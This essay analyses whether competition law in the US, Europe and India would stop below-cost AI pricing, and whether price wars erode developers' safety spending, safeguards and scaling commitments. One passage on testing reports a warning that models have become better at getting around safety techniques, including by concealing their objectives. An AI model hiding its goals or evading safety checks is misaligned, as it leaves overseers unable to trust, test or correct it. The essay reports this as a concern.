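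Anthropic would still have to prove that Google wanted to hurt its competitors. In the California Supreme Court's *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.*, a mobile network sold phones at a loss and made the money back on calls, which ruined the business of shops that sold only phones. The court ruled that a company is liable only if it wanted to injure its competitors, and that knowing they will suffer isn't enough. The law lets a jury presume this purpose from below-cost sales that injured a rival, but the defendant can rebut the presumption, and Google could say that it keeps Gemini cheap to attract searches and cloud customers. The Guardian had the editor's remarks as evidence of purpose, and Anthropic would need similar evidence from Google's internal records.

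Proving the cost would be difficult too. According to Justia's summary of the 2020 decision in *San Francisco Print Media Co. v. The Hearst Corp*, the San Francisco Examiner accused the Chronicle of selling advertising below cost. The Examiner lost without a trial after the judge excluded its expert's analysis of the Chronicle's costs. Dividing the cost of training Muse among Meta's advertising system, its free assistant and its business customers is much harder than dividing the cost of a printing press among advertisements.

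The Guardian sued in 2004 and the appeal ended in 2010. An AI developer with enough money to keep operating that long could recover large damages, but a small one might close before the trial.

### Should Congress or the courts change the rules?

By the end of 2024, federal officials had not brought a predatory pricing case in more than a decade. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told an agency workshop that the courts had built their test on a theory with little evidence behind it. She said start-ups often described fighting a giant that could cover its losses on one product with income from another. A test based on later price rises can miss this kind of subsidy.

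Scott Hemphill, a law professor at New York University, thinks the two parts of the test overlap, because a company that deliberately sells below cost presumably expects to recoup its losses. He argues that requiring separate proof of recoupment will often let guilty companies escape liability. He would have judges weigh both kinds of evidence together.

Below-cost pricing is good evidence that a company expects a return, but that return doesn't have to come from driving out rivals. For example, a company could recover its losses on an AI assistant through advertising. Hemphill's approach would work better if the plaintiff also had to show that the low price made sense only if rivals left the market.

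Hemphill also thinks judges give the cigarette case too much weight. Areeda argued it for Liggett, and Robert Bork, a prominent sceptic about predatory pricing, argued it for Brown & Williamson. Both accepted the main parts of the test, so the justices never heard a serious dispute about them. Hemphill would limit the Court's scepticism to industries with several large sellers, where a predator must share its later profits. This limit wouldn't help Anthropic much, because AI is such an industry. Hemphill acknowledges that later Supreme Court decisions have interpreted the case broadly.

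Defenders of the present rules think lawsuits are the greater danger. ICLE argues that large technology companies are a source of competition in AI, and that threatening them with legal action whenever they launch a product or add AI to an existing one would protect the current leaders. For example, if Meta had feared a lawsuit from OpenAI or Anthropic when it began selling models to businesses, it might have charged customers more.

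ICLE also points out that Google and Meta had far more data than OpenAI and still fell behind it in chatbots early on. That argument has held up less well, because some of ICLE's figures date from 2023. Barnett, who is just as sceptical of intervention, accepts that Google has since recovered some ground.

Barnett mainly objects that regulators confuse harm to competitors with harm to competition. If Microsoft adds a good assistant to its office software, customers benefit even though other developers lose sales. Barnett also wants regulators to compare the present market with a realistic alternative. Without money and computing power from large companies, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have competed. This is a strong argument against banning partnerships, but it is less relevant to below-cost pricing, since Google could keep supplying Anthropic without selling Gemini at a loss.

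New laws look unlikely to settle the argument soon. Brookings sees little chance that Congress will pass anything like the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill to stop large platforms from discriminating against rivals that depend on them. New York's senate passed a bill in 2021 to ban the abuse of a dominant position, but the state assembly did not. The bill would have presumed that any seller with at least 40% of a market was dominant. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic would have met that threshold and Google would not.

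### Could safety count as quality?

American antitrust law protects competition, and a judge wouldn't give Anthropic extra protection for testing its models more carefully than its rivals do. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that judges couldn't make an exception even if they thought competition was dangerous.

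Safety can still matter in an antitrust case if customers care about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law*, Marar (2024) defends the usual approach, in which judges ask whether conduct harms consumers through higher prices or lower quality. Marar accepts that some concerns about users' safety overlap with competition, but would leave others to separate laws. At the FTC workshop, Hemphill gave privacy as an example of something customers may lose when a distinctive company disappears.

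Suppose customers would pay an extra $2 a month for an assistant that is less likely to leak their data. If its maker leaves the market and the remaining assistants cost the same, each of those customers is $2 worse off, and a judge could count that as harm. Suppose the maker also spends $2 per customer to stop its model from helping terrorists make weapons. Nearly everyone this protects has no dealings with the company. If its customers wouldn't pay for that protection, and a remaining rival charges $2 less without it, a judge who considers only customers would conclude that they had gained from the maker's exit.

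The most serious AI risks fall mostly on people other than the buyer, so antitrust law would not account for much of what makes a safety-focused developer valuable. Safety is more likely to influence a case when it protects the buyer, such as a bank that doesn't want an AI agent to delete its records. But a developer whose customers will pay for that protection is better able to survive a price war without a court's help.

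Treating safety as quality wouldn't remove the need to prove below-cost pricing and recoupment. It might help with recoupment, because a survivor that keeps its price the same but cuts back on testing is giving customers less for their money, which the developer could argue is in effect a price rise. The developer would then need evidence that customers had lost something. The Future of Life Institute's index would be of limited use, because Google's lawyers could point out that Google and Anthropic received the same grade for risk assessment.

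## Would competition law in Europe and India stop it?

European law would help Anthropic more in a price war than American law, but probably not enough. A developer that complained to European regulators wouldn't have to prove that its rival could later earn back its losses, and it could argue that the rival's prices should cover the cost of training. But the European and Indian rules apply only to dominant companies, and the companies best able to subsidise AI don't dominate the AI market.

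### The European test for low prices

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position, meaning enough power to act largely independently of competitors and customers. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set the test for when low prices are abusive in 1991, in a case about the Dutch chemical company AKZO. A small British firm, ECS, sold chemicals for treating flour and had begun selling to plastics manufacturers, a more important market for AKZO. AKZO threatened ECS and undercut its prices in the flour business.

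The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set out the current version of the test. The table shows how it applies to the developer in the earlier example, whose average avoidable cost is $2.50 per million tokens and whose long-run incremental cost, which includes training, is $5.50.

| Dominant company's price | Compared with its costs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
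| Under $2.50 | Below average avoidable cost | Predatory |
| $2.50 to $5.50 | Covers avoidable cost but not training | Predatory if part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition |
| Over $5.50 | Covers everything | Not predatory |

A price of $3 would pass the usual American test, but a dominant company could break European law by charging it as part of a plan to drive out a competitor. The judges in the AKZO case reasoned that such prices can drive out companies that are just as efficient but have less money, which is also the danger in the long-purse theory. Regulators can prove such a plan from internal emails and threats, or from how long the low prices lasted and which customers the company targeted.

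The Court of Justice ruled in 1996, in a case about the carton maker Tetra Pak, that regulators don't have to prove recoupment and should be able to step in while competitors are only at risk of disappearing. It confirmed this in 2009, in a case about France Télécom's cheap broadband, though regulators may still consider recoupment as evidence. According to the European Commission, EU courts have never accepted a dominant company's argument that its predatory prices did no harm to competition.

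The Commission adopted the guidelines on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities, as it explains in *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. The guidelines, which don't bind judges, summarise past rulings and give the Commission's view where the courts haven't decided.

### Letters that paid for parcels

Cross-subsidy is not illegal in itself. In 2001 the European Commission found that Deutsche Post, which had a monopoly on letters in Germany, had carried parcels for mail-order companies at a loss for several years. The Commission objected because the parcel business had not covered its incremental costs. It fined Deutsche Post €24 million for loyalty discounts but did not fine it for the low prices, because the right measure of cost had been unclear at the time.

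Post Danmark, the Danish postal company, delivered advertising leaflets through a network it needed for letters anyway. It won a large supermarket customer from its main rival by charging less than its average total cost but more than its incremental cost. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that this pricing alone didn't prove an abuse.

Meta could make a similar argument about Muse, since it would presumably have trained a model for its own apps anyway. But suppose that without business customers, Meta would have trained a smaller model for $200 million instead of $300 million. The extra $100 million counts as a cost of selling tokens to businesses. Spread over 100 trillion tokens, it adds $1 per million and raises the long-run incremental cost to $3.50, so a price of $3 would not cover it. A regulator would have to work out what Meta would have trained without those customers, and Meta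 would hold most of the evidence.

### How Qualcomm shut out Icera

The Qualcomm case is the closest European precedent for a rich technology company selling below cost to drive out a start-up. Icera, a British company that made chips connecting phones and other devices to mobile networks, complained to the European Commission in June 2009. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abuse of a dominant position* (2024), Qualcomm supplied some of its chips below cost to two important customers, Huawei and ZTE, intending to eliminate Icera. The Commission found that Qualcomm was dominant from 2009 through 2011, with about 60% of the market.

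Qualcomm kept its losses small by targeting the customers that mattered most to Icera, and a rival could do the same with Anthropic's largest customers. Qualcomm's prices were below long-run incremental cost, according to the law firm Stibbe's *Qualcomm falls prey to EU court’s predatory pricing ruling*. The Commission didn't need to show that they were also below average variable cost because it had evidence of a plan.

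Nvidia bought Icera in May 2011 and closed the modem business in 2015. The Commission fined Qualcomm €242 million in July 2019, ten years after Icera complained. In September 2024 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, upheld the decision but cut the fine to €238.7 million. The fine goes to the EU, so Icera's former owners receive none of it.

Qualcomm appealed again in November 2024. *Appeal brought on 28 November 2024 by Qualcomm, Inc* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists its objections, including one to how the Commission allocated one-off engineering costs. Those costs are the nearest equivalent to the cost of training a model, so the ruling could affect any later case about AI. The Commission's new guidelines cite only the General Court's judgment, so the appeal was apparently still pending in September 2026.

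### Google's free maps

Bottin Cartographes, a French company, sold maps that businesses could put on their websites. Google offered a similar service free, with a paid version that had more features. Bottin sued in July 2009, and in January 2012 the Paris commercial court found that Google had abused a dominant position and ordered it to pay €500,000 in damages. Bottin then lost on appeal.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 25 novembre 2015* (2015) explains the reversal. The appeal judges had asked France's competition authority for an opinion. To save time, the authority assumed Google was dominant and looked only at whether it had sold below cost. Consultants hired by Google had run 20 cost tests for 2010 to 2013. In 18 of them, revenue from the free and paid versions together covered long-run incremental cost. In the other two, both for France in 2010, it covered only avoidable cost.

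Google passed these tests largely because the tests left out the cost of collecting and updating the maps. The judges accepted this because Google would have paid for the maps anyway to run its Google Maps site. Bottin had no such site and had to pay for its map data from what it charged businesses. As with Post Danmark's leaflets, the judges compared Google's price with the extra cost of adding one service, which was far less than a specialist had to spend.

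Bottin also failed to prove that Google planned to exclude rivals. Google charged the same prices in every country, which made a campaign against French competitors less likely. The judges accepted that a company can sensibly give one product away to attract users to another. Bottin didn't have to prove that Google could recoup its losses, but Google could use the difficulty of doing so as a defence. At least 16 companies had launched similar map services since 2006, and Amazon or Apple could have entered if Google had raised its prices.

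The evidence was weakest for 2007 to 2009, the years Bottin complained about. Google said it had no suitable cost data for that period, and the authority accepted that Google might have lost money. The judges relied on the low barriers to entry and the lack of evidence of a plan.

A free AI assistant would be easier to challenge under competition law than free maps, because every answer uses computing that Google could have saved or sold. The Paris judges refused to count income that Google gave up by not charging for its maps. The European Commission now thinks it may be appropriate to count forgone profit if there is clear evidence that the company could have earned it elsewhere. During a chip shortage, offers to rent a company's computing at a premium might provide that evidence.

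However, the guidelines allow regulators to count advertising income. The $7 assistant in the earlier example would then pass the test, because its price and advertising income together exceed its $10 cost.

### Who is dominant in AI?

Dominance is a bigger obstacle than cost. Under the guidelines, a sustained share of 50% or more normally shows dominance, and a company with less than 40% usually isn't dominant. On Menlo Ventures' figures, Anthropic had 40% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, and Google would have only about 35% even if Anthropic left and its customers spread across the remaining suppliers.

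European law might therefore restrict Anthropic's price cuts before it restricts Google's. OpenAI is the company most likely to count as dominant in consumer chatbots, given its large lead in the American market. A company can be dominant while losing money, so OpenAI's losses wouldn't exempt it from the rule. It could argue that market shares mean less in a fast-growing industry, and the guidelines accept that argument unless the shares stay high for a long time.

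A company can sometimes be liable for predatory pricing in a market it doesn't dominate if it dominates a closely linked one. Tetra Pak had about 90% of the market for cartons that keep milk fresh without refrigeration. The Court of Justice held it responsible for predatory pricing of ordinary cartons, where it was the leading supplier but not dominant. The two markets had many of the same customers and competitors, and Tetra Pak's near-monopoly in one gave it an advantage in the other.

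Google has a similar near-monopoly in search, and many people who use its search engine also use Gemini. OpenAI competes with Google in both markets, so it could make this argument about consumer assistants. Anthropic would find it much harder because it has no search engine and sells mainly to businesses, and Google isn't their leading AI supplier.

Microsoft's position in office software would help a developer more in a complaint about bundling, because the seller then has to be dominant only in the product that customers already need. The Commission used this approach in the Teams case, but only after Slack had been sold. Meta's dominance in messaging has little to do with the price it charges software companies for Muse.

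A developer could also complain that a cloud company charges too much for computing, relative to the price of its own AI, for the developer to compete profitably. If a rival pays $2.20 for the computing behind a million tokens and the cloud company sells equivalent tokens for $2, the rival loses money by matching that price, even if it is equally efficient. European law calls this a margin squeeze and bans it if the cloud company is dominant in computing. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes it hard to argue that any one of them is dominant.

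French law bans abusively low prices to consumers that could eliminate a competitor. This rule might not require dominance, since the text quoted in the Google Maps judgment doesn't mention it. Bottin lost on this point because its customers were businesses. A free consumer assistant could fall within the rule, but cheap tokens sold to software companies wouldn't.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

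The Commission moved much faster when Meta blocked its competitors. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. In March, Meta let rivals back in for a fee. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, competition commissioner Ribera (2026) described the fee as too high for rivals to sustain.

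On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, while its investigation continued (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It found that Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging, and didn't have to show that Meta was dominant in AI. The order can last until June 2029. Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its yearly revenue if it disobeys.

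Meta objected that the Commission had given "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" free use of a product that other businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about who benefits, since some of the complainants are large, but it had offered the same access free until January. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it.

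The order helps developers reach consumers but does not address price. A rival on WhatsApp still has to pay for every answer its assistant gives, while Meta AI is free to users. The order also matters little to a developer that sells mainly to businesses.

An emergency order against low prices would be harder to obtain, because the European Commission would first have to examine the company's costs and the order would raise prices for customers. In 1983, though, the Commission ordered AKZO to stop undercutting ECS while it investigated, more than two years before its final decision. The Commission says the order against Meta is only its second emergency order under the rules that have applied since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

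The Digital Markets Act, an EU law adopted in 2022, adds rules for the largest platforms, which apply without proof that a platform is dominant. It can require a company to let users change default settings and to give rival services the same access to phone features as its own. That could help ChatGPT compete with Gemini on Android phones. The Act's original list of covered services includes search engines, operating systems, messaging, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not AI models sold by the token. The Act also sets no minimum price, so Google could comply with it and still give Gemini away.

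### Free subscriptions in India

Indian phone companies have offered their customers free AI subscriptions. In July 2025 Bharti Airtel offered about 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, an AI search service that normally costs 17,000 rupees (about $200), according to Outlook Business' *Airtel Beats Jio to AI Chatbot Punch with Perplexity Tie-Up*. Its rival Reliance Jio then offered 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, with a list price of 35,100 rupees. OpenAI also made its ChatGPT Go plan free to Indian users for a year from 4 November, according to telecomlive.in's *Reliance Jio to offer Google AI Pro plan worth Rs 35,100 free*.

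These free offers cost less to provide than their list prices suggest. If a tenth of Airtel's customers used Perplexity and each cost $1 a month to serve, the bill would be $432 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but Perplexity is a start-up and would need help from its investors or Airtel. Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* reports that the companies hope to win users early and profit from the information those users provide.

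India's Competition Act bans predatory pricing only by dominant companies. In May 2025 the Competition Commission of India replaced its 2009 rules for calculating cost. Under the new rules, it normally uses average variable cost but can choose a broader measure, such as long-run incremental cost, to suit the industry. The choice can affect whether cheap tokens count as priced below cost, but free subscriptions are below cost on any measure.

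Jio's history shows how much depends on whether a company is dominant. When Jio launched its mobile network in September 2016 with free calls and data, its parent, Reliance Industries, earned most of its money from oil and chemicals. In *Reliance Jio*, Bhatia and Palepu noted that Airtel and two other companies controlled almost three-quarters of the market, and argued that Jio's pricing might not count as predatory even though its behaviour was predatory. Airtel complained, but the competition commission dismissed the case in 2017 because Jio was a newcomer with less than a tenth of subscribers. Within about three years Jio was India's largest mobile operator, and several smaller operators had failed or merged.

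A commission that followed the same reasoning would be unlikely to pursue a case over Google's offer while ChatGPT remained popular. Indian law does forbid a company from using dominance in one market to enter or protect another, and the commission has already found Google dominant in smartphone operating systems. But a complainant would have to connect that dominance to an offer Google made through Jio.

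A column in Business Standard compared the Airtel offer with Microsoft's inclusion of a media player in Windows, which the European Commission ruled illegal in 2004. The comparison is weak because nearly every personal computer ran Windows, whereas Airtel competes with a phone company that gives away a different assistant. *Material influence in the age of AI* (2026), from the Indian law school NLIU, considers whether regulators might treat partnerships like Airtel's as giving one company influence over another. Merger rules would then apply, but they aren't designed to deal with low prices. India's competition commission doesn't appear to have opened a case about any of the three offers.

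### Ten years to a decision

| Case | Complaint or investigation began | First decision | Latest stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qualcomm and Icera | June 2009 | July 2019 | Court upheld most of the fine in September 2024; further appeal |
| Google Maps in France | July 2009 | January 2012 | Reversed in November 2015 |
| Google's Android rules | April 2015 | July 2018 | Final ruling in July 2026 |
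| Meta's WhatsApp rules | December 2025 | June 2026 (temporary order) | Appeal filed in August 2026 |

If a case took as long as Qualcomm's, a complaint about AI prices filed when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 would get its first decision in December 2032, but Anthropic could match an 80% price cut for only about three years. Google's €4.1 billion fine for using its Android phone operating system to block rivals became final eight years after the Commission imposed it, according to The Irish Times' *EU top court dismisses Google fight against record €4.1bn EU antitrust fine* (2026).

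Slow cases could still deter predation if companies feared the eventual fine, but a fine proportionate to Qualcomm's would add little to the $53 billion that the price war itself might cost. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its yearly revenue, which would be about $51 billion for Alphabet at its current rate of sales. Qualcomm's original fine was only about 1.3% of its revenue. The same proportion for Alphabet would be about $6.5 billion, and if Google expected to pay it in ten years, it would be worth about $2.5 billion today at a 10% discount rate.

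Regulators also bring few such cases. The Qualcomm decision was the Commission's first on predatory pricing since 2003, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm's Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling*. A developer could instead sue in a national court, as Bottin did, getting its first judgment in two and a half years. That would be soon enough to help a company with Anthropic's reserves, but a start-up with only enough money for 18 months would already have closed.

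## Does price pressure weaken safety work while firms survive?

A price war could make a developer cut back on safety long before it ran out of money, but there is little sign that the leading American developers have done so. They loosened their safety frameworks before the price cuts of 2026, and they cited rivals' behaviour and a lack of regulation. Safeguards that check every request have also become cheap. Delaying or withholding a model costs much more, so a developer short of money would probably give up those measures first.

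### The cost of checking every request

Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, smaller AI programs that read a conversation and block it if it seems to involve, for example, making a chemical weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers estimated that the first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to serve customers. They counted the tokens in 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot and worked out what it would cost for classifiers to read them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

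*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computing. A probe, which is a simple calculation on signals the model already produces while it answers, screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. On the researchers' own data, this used a hundredth of the computing needed to run their small classifier on everything, and it was harder to trick. Anthropic put the new system's overhead at about 1%.

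Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). A safeguard that added 1% to that whole computing bill would cut the profit margin by 0.6 points (58% × 1%), and one that added 23.7% would cut it by about 14 points, almost all of Anthropic's 15% adjusted margin. With share-based pay and charitable contributions included, the margin was already minus 3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*, 2026).

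Both results are upper limits because the 58% includes training and research, while classifiers run only when a model answers customers. Anthropic also doesn't need to screen its weakest models if they would not help someone make a weapon. If serving customers costs about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as estimated earlier, the first classifiers would have cost less than four percentage points of revenue. The table shows each cost in the same units.

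| Safeguard's overhead | Added to all computing | Added to serving only | Serving only, after an 80% price cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 23.7% | 14 | 3.6 | 17.8 |

The last column assumes that Anthropic matches an 80% price cut and its customers use as much as before. The safeguard would cost the same, but revenue would be a fifth as large, so the safeguard would take five times the share of revenue. The first classifiers would cost about $600 million of the $850 million a quarter that Anthropic would have left after serving its customers, and the newer ones about $25 million. Managers would be under great pressure to switch off the first classifiers but would hardly notice the cost of the newer ones. Research that makes safeguards cheaper therefore makes them more likely to stay in use during a price war.

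### People, time and lost sales

Safety staff are a modest expense for a company of Anthropic's size. It spent $1.71 billion on all its staff in the third quarter, mostly in shares, which was about 10% of revenue. In November it moved more than 100 technical employees from work on leading models to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). TechRadar calculated that Anthropic's average employee costs a little over $100,000 a month. At that rate, 100 people cost about $30 million a quarter, or 0.2% of revenue. The progress they would otherwise have made on the next model is a bigger loss to Anthropic than the money.

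Delays set a developer back much more. Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

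Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $500 million a month while it is the best available, and rivals will catch up four months after the planned release date. A six-week delay would shorten the lead to two and a half months and cost $750 million, about 25 times the cost of employing 100 staff for a quarter. The cost to Anthropic should be lower than this kind of calculation suggests, because the company has continued its smaller-scale research and expects to make up some of the lost time.

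A price war changes the cost of delaying a release in two opposite ways. Lower prices reduce the profit from each month in the lead, so a delay costs less. But if every model except the best sells for little more than the cost of serving it, a developer earns nearly all its profit while it is ahead, and a six-week delay could cost it much of the year's profit. The second effect seems likely to be stronger for a company like Anthropic, which charges more than its rivals and can only do so while its models are better.

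Thorough testing may also take longer. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline. If so, a developer that keeps its testing budget the same will learn less about each new model.

The largest potential cost of safety work is the revenue a developer loses by holding back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. If general sales of Mythos would have added 10% to Anthropic's revenue, two months without them cost it about $770 million in sales. The lost profit was probably smaller, because chips were scarce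 and Anthropic could use the ones Mythos would have needed to serve customers of its other models.

Amodei cites the Mythos delay as one of several decisions that were good for safety and costly to Anthropic, alongside strict biological safeguards and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the costs were substantial but suspects that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Outsiders can't easily check the costs, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned otherwise.

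### When a company has less to lose

A price war can also make a developer more willing to take risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a $200 million round of testing would remove the danger. If the company is worth $100 billion and would have to pay for the damage, its expected loss is $500 million, so it should pay for the testing. If a price war has reduced its value to $5 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million and its shareholders do better if it skips the testing. Other people bear the remaining $450 million of expected damage.

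Insurers could restore the incentive to test models by charging more to cover untested ones. But Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps even for the whole insurance industry. If so, the incentive would have to come from managers' consciences or from regulators.

Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, still has a lot to lose. The problem is more serious for a small developer that is close to failure and hopes one impressive release will save it.

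### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' published rules show more clearly how competition affects safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. But the policy already allowed that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

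Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to stop. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models, and outsiders review some of the reports. It lists its recommendations for the whole industry separately. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors, and the July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), kept it.

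Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also blamed a shift in policy towards competitiveness and growth, and said discussion of safety had made little headway in Washington, according to Firstpost, an Indian news site.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. It values the new risk reports, although they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. A more basic objection is that a risk report can describe a danger in detail without obliging anyone to stop training the model.

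OpenAI had added a clause about rivals ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its own safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. To do so, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, announce the change to its safeguards, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

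Google DeepMind made a similar argument in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others did the same.

The reasoning is sound in some cases. For example, blocking ChatGPT from explaining how to make a weapon achieves little if anyone can download a model that explains it. The reasoning is weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own model acting against instructions, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first.

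These clauses could also let a price war weaken safeguards at companies that can afford to maintain them. Suppose three developers score 9, 8 and 6 on their safeguards, and only the third runs short of money and drops to 3. A rule like OpenAI's would let the first two drop to just above 3 if they judged that this added little to the overall risk. They would probably stop well short of that, because they would have to announce the change and their customers and staff might object.

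### Price, capability or politics?

Price pressure is unlikely to have caused these changes. Google and OpenAI published their clauses in early 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, three months before Google first cut its subscription prices. Token prices had been falling for years by then, but Anthropic's sales were growing too fast for a shortage of money to explain its decision.

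Capability and politics are harder to separate. Keeping Anthropic's pledge to pause would have weakened its position because rivals would have kept going, and no law required them to stop. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The same pause would have weakened Anthropic's position much less if a law had required every company to stop.

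Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it puts the responsibility on rivals and governments. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode pointed to signs that Anthropic itself was speeding up the race, including deals for $500 billion of computing and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that such investments were ordinary business, and that Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is at the front. The claim about influence may be true, but it would justify almost any investment that kept Anthropic ahead.

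Anthropic's October filing to sell shares suggested that the company would do little to slow down by itself. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would accept independent evaluators inside the company but wanted any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. He also noted Anthropic's claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay, though no rival had agreed to match it.

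Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model is good evidence that competition hadn't removed all of the company's freedom to be careful. The delay came after months of price cuts and a quarter with an operating loss. But it also came less than two weeks after a share sale that raised $81 billion, so the company could afford to wait (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

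Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its shorter wait an experiment, so competition may not explain the difference, but 14 days may roughly indicate how long Anthropic thinks it can wait if its competitors don't.

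According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger further safety requirements. If Anthropic relaxed those requirements after a quarter of falling revenue, price pressure would be a much more plausible explanation than it was in February.

Shareholders could add to the pressure. Before the share sale, Forrester analysts predicted in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that public investors would demand predictable growth and profit. They expected Anthropic to work on making its coding tool cheaper to run before making it more capable. Those priorities might help safety if they slowed the capability race, but the same investors could question a long delay for safety work. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to ignore them on most matters.

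### Supermarkets, airlines and inspection garages

Other industries have much better data on how competition affects quality. In a 2011 study of American supermarkets, David Matsa used records from government price collectors, who note when a product is missing. He found that competition from Walmart reduced empty shelves at large chains by about a third. Shoppers notice when a product has run out and can go elsewhere, so the chains had a strong reason to improve.

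In a second study of the same industry, Matsa found that heavily indebted supermarkets had more empty shelves. They apparently spent less on keeping products in stock because they needed the cash to pay their lenders. Competition and financial strain can therefore have opposite effects on quality, and a price war involves both.

Nancy Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American airlines is closer to the worry that price pressure will weaken safety work at AI companies. Using data from 1957 to 1986, she found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was clearest among smaller airlines. Poor management could have lowered both profits and safety, so the study doesn't prove that a lack of money caused the accidents. It also doesn't show that price competition makes flying more dangerous overall. American accident rates continued to fall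 after 1978, when the government began to let airlines set their own fares. Regulators still inspected the planes, and better technology made all airlines safer.

Competition did more damage where customers wanted lower standards. Victor Bennett and three colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. They reported in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, though the exhaust affects other people. The state limited what garages could charge for a test, so they had little room to compete on price and competed through leniency instead. This suggests that standards can fall without a price war, and that a minimum price for AI might not protect them.

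Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings that investors rely on. In 2011 Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. However, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found in 2015 that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for differences between industries. The ratings evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from garages.

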